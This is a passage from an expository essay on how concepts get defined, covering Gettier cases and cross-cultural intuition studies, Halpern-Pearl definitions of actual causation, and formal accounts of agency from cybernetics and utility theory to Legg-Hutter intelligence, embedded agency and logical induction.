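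In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reasons for it. He still doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in the wrong man's pocket.

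Gettier states the two assumptions that the example relies on. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The other is that a person who is justified in believing something and correctly deduces a conclusion from it is also justified in believing the conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agreed that Gettier had refuted the definition.

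### Two repairs and a recipe

One repair is *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that usually leads to true beliefs. In the standard counterexample, you drive through a district with three fake barn fronts for every real barn, and nobody can tell them apart from the road. You look at a real barn and believe it is a barn. Your eyesight is a reliable way of recognising barns, and your belief is true, but you would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. A reliabilist could answer that eyesight isn't reliable in that district, but would then have to say how large an area counts.

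Another repair requires that there be no further evidence that would undermine the belief if the person learned of it. This deals with the barn case and with Smith, who would drop his conclusion if he heard that Jones wasn't getting the job.

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, answers with the case of a doctor who diagnoses a patient with virus X. He has all the symptoms and very high levels of antibodies against it. No other known virus fits the symptoms, and the doctor has access to no significant evidence against her diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. By coincidence, the patient has also caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any effect. The doctor's belief that he has virus X is therefore true, but it isn't knowledge.

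Counting evidence that the doctor has no way of getting, such as the existence of the unknown virus, would exclude this case. It would also make the requirement that P be true redundant, because there is always some fact that would undermine a false belief, so no false belief could meet the stronger condition.

Zagzebski argues that this problem affects every definition of knowledge as true belief plus a further condition that usually goes with truth but doesn't guarantee it. Such a condition allows some false beliefs. A critic can construct a counterexample by taking one of these and changing the story so that the belief is true for a reason unconnected with the person's grounds for it.

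She applies this to Alvin Plantinga's theory, which requires a person's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. She takes him for her husband, whom she has seen there many times in the same conditions, but he is her husband's brother, who she thinks is in Australia. Nobody is trying to fool her, and her eyes are working as well as they usually do. Her belief that her husband is in the living room satisfies Plantinga's condition but is false. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she can't see him, the belief is true, but Mary still doesn't know it.

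Ville's theorem had a similar effect on definitions of randomness, since it ruled out every countable set of selection rules at once. Zagzebski sees three ways to escape her argument. One can choose a further condition that guarantees truth, which few philosophers have been willing to do. One can choose a condition so loosely tied to truth that knowledge is mostly luck, and then accept that Smith knows. Or one can mention luck in the definition itself. Knowledge may therefore still have a definition, but not the kind philosophers had been looking for, in which the further condition is closely tied to truth without guaranteeing it.

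### Whose intuitions?

Pust (2001) points out in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions* that a counterexample has force only because people have an intuition that conflicts with the theory. Zagzebski's recipe also depends on the intuition that Mary doesn't know. For nearly forty years, the people consulted about such cases were mostly philosophers.

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich put a case to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He is unaware that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it. About 74% of 66 students with Western backgrounds said that he only believes it, compared with 43%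 of students with East Asian backgrounds and 39% of those with South Asian backgrounds. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that if intuitions vary like this, philosophers can't use their own to establish what knowledge is.

But each of the two Asian groups had only 23 students. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the test and found no evidence of the difference, and FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the result as a failure to replicate. A second attempt in 2015, with participants recruited online and in person, also failed.

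Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. Stich was one of the three researchers behind the original result. They excluded participants who thought the beliefs in the stories were unjustified, which left 245 of the original 521. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home. He rings a hospital and hears that a Mary Jones is there after a car crash. That patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital.

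Machery and colleagues asked about knowledge in two ways. When people chose between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", between 65% and 95% denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story. When they chose simply between knowing and not knowing, only about a third of the Bengali speakers denied it. Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná* can also express mere belief. With the longer wording, people denied knowledge much less often in a plain case of someone looking at a red table in good light, which suggests that the wording alone doesn't explain the denials.

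*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) was a larger study that used the hospital story at 24 sites in 23 countries. It covered 17 languages and had 2,838 participants, of whom 2,230 remained after exclusions. People in a wide range of countries shared the intuition that Paul doesn't know, though not equally often. Compared with people in France, people at 15 sites were more likely to share it on the simple question, and people at 11 sites were more likely to on the longer question. Bedouins in Israel were less likely to share it on the longer question, but the sample included only 21 of them. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking shared the intuition more often, and gender made no detectable difference.

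These results make the 2001 finding look like an accident of small samples, but they don't show that people agree about every Gettier case. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, reports three experiments on an earlier finding that people are readier to attribute knowledge when the evidence is authentic than when it only appears to be evidence. Bob's evidence about the Buick, for example, was good until the theft, while Paul's was about a stranger all along. Some of the results did not fit the same kind of effect in both the United States and India.

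Even universal agreement would not show that an intuition is correct. Most of Tall and Vinner's students agreed that 1/x is discontinuous, but mathematicians kept the definition under which it is continuous. In 2003 the philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that a good theory may overrule a counterexample in philosophy too. The justified-true-belief definition is simple and gets most cases right, so he thought it could be correct even though nearly everyone thinks that Smith doesn't know. He may be right, but mathematicians needed their definition of continuity to prove theorems, and zoologists could make many generalizations about fish once they excluded whales. The old definition of knowledge has little comparable support to justify keeping it despite Gettier's cases.

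Strevens has a different defence of the method of cases, which he thinks can lead to knowledge even if all our present judgments are false. On his view, a word refers to whatever its users would probably apply it to under ideal conditions, and reasoning from cases tends to move us towards that use. Andow grants this for the sake of argument but replies that it isn't enough. Someone lost in a wood may guess the way north better than chance, but that doesn't justify guessing if they have a compass. To defend the method, one has to compare it with the alternatives, such as doing more experiments.

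### Two rocks and a bottle

Smoking causes cancer in general, but a court may need to know whether it caused a particular man's cancer. That is a question of *actual causation*, or what caused a particular event. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, which counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A.

The test fails in a well-known story. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. By the but-for test, her throw is not a cause, although her rock broke the bottle.

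The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that uses causal models, which researchers have since also used to define agents. A *causal model* is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how it responds to the others. For the bottle, each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- ST and BT: Suzy throws, Billy throws;
- SH = ST: Suzy's rock hits if she throws;
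- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0: Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit;
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1: the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

In the story ST and BT are both 1, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, we replace whatever determined ST with ST = 0 and leave the other equations alone. Then SH = 0, BH = 1 and BS = 1, so the bottle still shatters. The equations work in one direction only, so stopping Suzy's rock in mid-air by setting SH to 0 doesn't change whether she threw it.

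The latest of the three versions of the definition is the simplest. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, counts X = x as an actual cause of an event when

1. X = x and the event both happened;
2. there is some other value x′ of X, and some set of other variables (possibly empty), such that if we set X to x′ and hold those variables at the values they actually had, the event does not happen;
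3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

X can stand for several variables together. Without the third condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

To test Suzy's throw, we hold BH at 0, because Billy's rock did not hit. If we then set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because whatever we hold fixed at its actual value, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

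### Three versions in fourteen years

The 2001 version let us set the other variables to values they never had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we could suppose that Billy didn't throw, and then the bottle shatters only if she does. But we could also suppose that Suzy didn't throw, which seems to make Billy's throw a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore required that, with the supposed cause in place and the other changes made, the event still happen when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because if Suzy doesn't throw and we return BH (whether Billy's rock hits the bottle) to its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't shatter even though Billy throws.

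In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which the safeguard failed. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition lets us suppose that B shot and C didn't, in which case the prisoner's death depends on A. Under that definition, A's loading the gun is therefore a cause of the death, even though nobody fired it. The 2005 version requires the death to occur even when we make only some of these changes. If we remove C's shot and leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

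In the next counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, although an assassin has decided not to poison it. The 2005 definition counts the antidote as a cause of the employer's survival, because his survival would depend on it if the coffee were poisoned. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation must involve more than the equations. He added a ranking of how normal situations are and considered only those at least as normal as what happened, which excludes the one where the coffee is poisoned.

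That repair also has a counterexample. An engineer switches a train from the left track to the right. The two tracks join again further on, and both are blocked. The 2005 definition counts her flipping the switch as a cause of the train not arriving, because it allows us to suppose that the left track was clear. The ranking permits this supposition because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one.

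The 2015 version avoids all these results by allowing only actual values. The table gives the three versions' verdicts on cases that Halpern discusses.

| Supposed cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | cause | no | no |
| Antidote when there is no poison | cause | cause | part of a cause |
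| Lightning, when a dropped match would also have burned the forest | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Antidote that leads the assassin to add poison | cause | cause | cause |

In the fifth case, the lightning and the match are a cause only together under the 2015 version. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. In the last case, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. It seems wrong to say that the antidote saved anyone, but survival depends on the antidote if we hold the poison fixed. Halpern brings back the ranking by normality to deal with this.

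### Few stories and many models

In 2010 Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues objected to philosophers' whole procedure of testing definitions of actual causation on a handful of stories, most with only a few variables, when the number of possible models is enormous. An event can depend on two yes-or-no variables in 16 ways. With five variables there are 2³² ways, or about 4.3 billion, and a definition has to cover all of them.

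In one of their examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so they all go on the round-up. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, all five votes are causes of this outcome, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, only the first vote is a cause. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes were both causes.

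He replies by adding variables that record which of the three rules decided the outcome. All three versions then count the first two votes as causes. He gives a similar reply about a lamp with three switches, each of which has three positions. The lamp is on when at least two switches are in the same position or, equivalently, when at least one position is empty. Suppose one switch is in the first position and the other two are in the third. The switch in the first position seems irrelevant if the lamp needs two matching switches, but it seems to help if the lamp needs an empty position, since it leaves the second position empty. Both descriptions give the same equation, so a model needs further variables to distinguish the two mechanisms.

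This is a fair point about the lamp, but it makes the definition harder to test. When a verdict looks wrong, a researcher can blame either the definition or the choice of variables, and one who wants a particular answer can keep adding variables until they get it. Blaming the variables also does nothing to prevent a bad verdict in a model that nobody has examined.

The number of models does not by itself rule out a definition. Shannon's three requirements left only one formula for infinitely many sets of probabilities, and Turing's definition likewise covers infinitely many functions. In both cases something other than a list of examples supported the definition. Halpern also offers support beyond examples. He proves that all three versions accept as a cause any single event that passes the but-for test, which covers the most common cases. He also proves that, in the worst case, causes are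 easier to compute under the 2015 version than under the earlier ones. He writes that ideally he would have proved that some version is the right one, but he knows of no convincing way to argue for that, and the best one can hope for is to show that a definition is useful.

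## Agency as feedback, utility and intelligence, 1943 to 2018

Researchers who wanted a mathematical account of goals started from what their field could already describe exactly. Engineers started from feedback, economists from preferences, computer scientists from rewards, and biologists from the living cell.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

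*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not how it works inside. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock doesn't, because its orderly movement has no final condition, and neither does a gun, because it can just as well fire at random.

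Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and use feedback to make the idea more exact. In *negative feedback*, the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo pointing to the left of its target turns right, and stops turning once it points at the target. If it turns too far each time, it swings from side to side more and more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, swing a glass of water in the same way as they bring it to their mouths, and spill it. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

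A thermostat and its heater meet the paper's definition, though the paper doesn't mention them, because the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature controls the heating. It doesn't matter that somebody else chose the temperature, since the origin of a goal plays no part in the method. Rosenblueth and colleagues separate simple cases from complex ones by how much an object predicts. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, which puts it in the same class as the thermostat. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

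The definition may also be too narrow. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. But they also describe a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is over before any signal from the frog could correct it.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A thermostat has one goal and takes no risks. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to describe someone who has to weigh many outcomes against one another under uncertainty. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, which give each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and used four axioms:

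- *completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- *transitivity*: someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N;
- *independence*: someone who prefers L to M also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M, if the alternative to both is the same;
- *continuity*: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

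The theorem is that preferences meet these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof gives the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. For any outcome B in between, continuity means that some chance of A (with C otherwise) is exactly as good as B for certain. If that chance is 70%, then u(B) = 0.7. By independence, we can replace B with its equivalent in a lottery that gives B or C with equal probability, so the lottery is as good as a 35% chance of A. Its expected utility is also ½ × 0.7 = 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of A equal to its expected utility, and a larger chance is better. The scale is arbitrary, like that of a thermometer, so we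 could also use utilities of 0, 70 and 100.

Therefore, if a person's preferences meet the axioms, a single function u can summarise them. The theorem doesn't show that the person calculates u, or that anything in their brain corresponds to it. It also doesn't restrict what the outcomes are, so an outcome can be the entire history of what someone saw and did.

That freedom lets a utility function fit almost any behaviour. Take any policy that always gives a definite action, and let

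U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy gives, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum. A rock's policy is to do nothing, so U is 1 as long as the rock does nothing. A policy that acts at random also maximises a utility function, one that gives every history the same value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that we can never observe behaviour that conflicts with having a utility function, because the function could rate that history above all others. "Maximises some utility function" is therefore far too broad a definition of an agent.

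### What coherence arguments prove

Economists and philosophers have often defended the axioms by describing how people who violate them could lose money. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with a cherry, they pay to swap it for a banana, then for an apple, then for the original cherry, and have lost three pence. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* claims that there are compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence.

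Writers on AI safety have used these *coherence arguments* to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and so will pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah objected to the last step. He argued that every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising utility doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this argument is technically sound, but says Shah missed an important connection between maximising utility and being goal-directed.

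The money pump argument assumes that the person trading in circles cares about what they end up with. If they enjoy swapping fruit, they have paid three pence for entertainment rather than lost it. Defenders of coherence arguments reply that nobody expects an AI system to have such tastes, because developers train systems by grading results, and this training would remove a habit of making circular trades at a loss. That is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about results, but it depends on how they are trained and doesn't follow from the axioms.

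AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses Shah's point using the example of a creature that just twitches. It argues that whatever a creature cares about, it does best to give those things consistent values and maximise the expected total. This may well explain why a system that already has some goals would come to pursue them more consistently, but we can't use it to determine whether the twitching creature has any goals.

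In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes an earlier step. Many authors had cited theorems as showing that anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that another available strategy beats. Thornley says that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes its axioms as given, and money-pump arguments support those axioms only with further assumptions, which Thornley thinks may well be false.

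His main target is completeness. Suppose you can't rank a job in Prague against a job in Oslo. You aren't indifferent between them, because adding $100 to the Prague salary wouldn't make you prefer Prague. Now suppose you have the Prague job with the extra $100. If someone offers you Oslo instead, you may accept, since you don't prefer the job you have. If they then offer you Prague without the $100, you may accept that too. You would then have the job you started with, minus $100.

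Thornley proposes a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. If you gave up Prague with the $100, you refuse Prague without it. Critics say that this amounts to preferring Oslo to the lower-paid Prague job, so your preferences are becoming complete. But under the same rule, someone who had Oslo from the start could still swap it for the lower-paid Prague job. The rule makes choices depend on the past, so no fixed ranking of the three jobs describes it. Thornley seems right that incomplete preferences needn't lead to losses.

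John Wentworth's example of incomplete preferences is a market. Suppose two traders, Ann and Bob, agree to a change only if it makes neither worse off. Write (2, 1) for a state that is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob. The market will not move from (2, 1) to (1, 2), because Ann would refuse, or from (1, 2) to (2, 1), because Bob would refuse. It isn't indifferent between the two states either, because Bob would still refuse to leave (1, 2) if the first state were improved to (3, 1). The market therefore has no utility function of the kind in the theorem. Yet nobody can pump money out of it, since every change it accepts leaves both traders at least as well off.

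The traders might still do better by agreeing in advance to act as one. Suppose they are at (2, 2), and a coin toss will offer them a move to either (5, 1) or (1, 5). Without an agreement, the trader who would drop to 1 would refuse the move. If they both promise beforehand to accept whichever move comes up, each expects 3 instead of 2. So traders who can make binding agreements have a reason to behave more like a single utility maximiser, although nothing forces them to.

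### From ten definitions to a formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) was a separate attempt that began with the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter collected ten definitions by psychologists, such as the ability to solve new problems and the capacity to learn or profit by experience. They picked out three features of an intelligent individual: it interacts with an environment, succeeds by the standard of some goal, and copes with situations it couldn't have fully anticipated. They summarized these by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

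They had chosen the ten definitions because they took a similar view, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. They also discuss definitions that differ, including Lewis Terman's, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which they reject because it leaves abstract thinking undefined.

To turn the summary into mathematics, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent is simply a policy. The goal is to collect reward, and since the environment decides what earns it, a game of chess and a maze can both be environments. The *universal intelligence* of a policy π is

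Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ V(π, e),

where the sum runs over every environment e in a set E.

E covers the "wide range" of environments by including every one whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

V(π, e) is the total reward that π can expect in e. Legg and Hutter first considered discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But any fixed rate makes the agent ignore what happens beyond some point in the future, and some tasks always require looking further ahead. Planning five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition without an adjustable parameter. Capping the total reward avoids choosing a rate, because each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time.

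K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 has a weight of about one in a million. A weighting of this kind is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people who are asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 58 as wrong, so they already reward choosing the simpler rule.

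Legg and Hutter check the formula against cases whose order seems clear. An agent that acts at random gets a low score, and so does Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because it is useless outside chess. An agent that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher than both. It still fails in a simple playground, where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, none for climbing it, and a much larger one for sliding down. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs the slide to get the larger reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined. It weighs all the environments in E by 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾, updates these weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

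No program can compute Υ exactly, because none can compute K. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. Nobody can test a sequence for every regularity, but defining randomness by a fixed list of tests would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. This is a fair defence of the formula as a definition, but it doesn't provide a practical test, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building one is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

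The formula also assumes an agent and a goal, both of which a definition of agency has to explain. It gives every policy a score, including a rock's, so someone has to decide beforehand which part of the world is the agent. The goal is also set from outside, through the reward. A person who ignored the reward would get a low score however well they pursued their own aims.

### The choice of reference machine

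The programs run on a universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. As with strings, choosing a different reference machine can change K by up to a constant. That constant doesn't affect which sequences are Martin-Löf random, but in Υ, adding 20 to K(e) divides the weight of e by about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage the choice of reference machine can do. They take any computable policy, such as "always press the left button", and define an environment, called hell, that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, hell gives a reward of 0 for ever. One can choose a reference machine that gives hell a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of only ε/2, for some small ε.

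AIXI with this machine never finds out that hell isn't real. As long as it keeps pressing the left button, hell and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so nothing it observes is evidence against hell. Scaled to add up to 1, the weight of hell stays at 1/(1 + ε) and the weight of the usual mixture at ε/(1 + ε). Pressing another button yields no reward if hell is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0099, so AIXI keeps pressing the left button if doing so has an expected value of even 0.02.

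AIXI with an unsuitable machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when we measure its intelligence with a different machine. Any computable policy, including one that always presses the left button, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if we choose the machine to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter had helped to propose the measure, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

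Excluding machines that have hell as one of their simplest environments, on the grounds that they are perverse, would require a definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter call one of their own constructions unnatural, but they report that no such definition is in sight. Legg and Hutter had rejected a fixed discount rate because it left an adjustable number in the definition, yet the choice of reference machine leaves much more room for adjustment. By contrast, the definition of computability covers the same functions whether one uses Turing's machines or Church's notation.

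### Three conditions from biology

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), ask what makes something an agent at all. They reviewed definitions from artificial intelligence and robotics and found that most relied on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which are as hard to define as "agent". They propose three conditions:

- *individuality*: the system itself maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings;
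- *interactional asymmetry*: the system is the active source of what it does in its environment;
- *normativity*: the system acts according to a norm of its own, by which it can succeed or fail.

Their test cases show why they want all three.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
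| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

They reached the second condition by testing proposals against counterexamples, much as philosophers writing about knowledge have. They first rejected the proposal that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, as Rosenblueth and colleagues had said, because the wind supplies most of the energy for a bird's gliding. They then rejected statistical measures of whether the agent or the environment influences the other, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent. Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment at certain times, as the bird does when it tilts its wings and the diver does by jumping.

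A thermostat fails the third condition, because a wrong temperature is a failure only for the people in the room. Some circumstances are good or bad for a bacterium because of how it is organised, since it stops existing if its chemical reactions stop. Barandiaran and colleagues build this into their final definition, in which an agent is a network of interdependent processes that would run down in isolation, and it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

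A person on hunger strike seems to be a counterexample. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the self-sustaining processes need not be biological, since they also include habits and social practices. On that reading a company might also qualify as an agent. A chess program or any other machine that did nothing to maintain itself would not, even if it pursued its aim more effectively than any person. The definition is therefore of little use to someone who wants to predict what such a machine will do. It is also not yet formal, since Barandiaran and colleagues say that "depends on" and "maintains" can mean different things in different systems and that their account of asymmetry is incomplete.

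Still, they ask where the agent ends and the world begins, while Legg and Hutter assume an answer.

### An agent inside the world it models

The utility theorem and Legg and Hutter's formula both treat the agent as separate from its environment, like a video game player who affects the game only by pressing buttons. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first published as a web series in 2018, is about agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, and aimed more to clear up confusion about such agents than to build anything.

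AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its environment. Its hypotheses include only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute AIXI, so none of them contains AIXI. It therefore can't represent the possibility that a falling object might crush the computer it runs on. A real agent also faces other problems that an agent outside its environment does not. It is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It may want to build a successor that it can trust, and it consists of parts that could work against one another.

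Even a very easy choice can go wrong for an embedded agent. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets what it takes. The agent is a program that knows its own code. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it gets. For a long but limited time, it searches for a proof of some statement of the form

if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y,

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks sensible, since the agent takes the smaller note only after proving that it pays more.

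Now let S be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof the agent can find. Then it takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. In that case A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much, since it knows its own code.
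4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

So S has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds it and takes the $5. (Since the search is limited, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Everything the agent has proved is true, but it mistakenly treats "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what it would get by taking the $10. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. In a causal model, we could replace the equation for the action and leave the others alone. But here the action follows from the agent's code by logic alone. It is mathematically impossible for this code to return 10 when it actually returns 5, so if we suppose that it does, it isn't clear which other facts to keep. The player outside the game avoids this difficulty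 because the game's rules don't determine which button they press.

### One criterion in place of a list

An agent that reasons about its own code has to deal with mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, even if finding a proof would take centuries. Researchers wanted a better account in which, among other things, the probabilities of a statement and its negation come to add up to 1, and a reasoner notices patterns before it can prove them. But it was unclear whether one method could have all the properties they wanted.

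*Logical Induction* (2016) replaced the list with a single criterion. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain it in terms of a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that a program can carry out in a reasonable (polynomial) time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

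The desired properties then follow, because a reasoner without them would lose money. Suppose shares in a statement and its negation kept costing 90 cents together. A trader could buy both, collect $1 whichever is true, and repeat this forever. So the two prices must eventually add up to $1.

The same reasoning applies to patterns, such as the series of statements "the nth digit of π is 7" for values of n so large that nobody has calculated the digits. If about one in ten of these statements is true but the price stays at 50 cents, a trader who sells the shares gains 40 cents per share on average. The trader can limit the risk by waiting for earlier digits to be calculated before selling more. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better. If a fast program can list statements that are all provable, their prices must approach $1, even when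 the proofs are too long for anyone to have found yet.

Ville had used a gambler in a similar way to show a flaw in von Mises's definition of random sequences. The definition of a logical inductor also depends on which traders we allow, and restricting them to polynomial time is a choice. Unlike Shannon's requirements, it doesn't single out one answer, because different logical inductors can set different prices. The 2016 paper also describes a program that satisfies the definition. The program pools all the permitted traders, much as Martin-Löf's universal test pools all the tests, and each day it sets prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

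The criterion applies only in the long run, so a price can be badly wrong on any particular day, and the program is far too slow to use. *Logical Induction* therefore compares it with Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no program can carry out, rather than with practical algorithms. The criterion also does not solve the five-and-ten problem. To estimate what it would get if it took the $10, an agent could divide the price of "I take the $10 and get $10" by the price of "I take the $10". But if the agent is nearly certain that it will take the $5, both prices are close to zero, and their ratio may be uninformative.

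## Agents identified by prediction, 1971 to 2026

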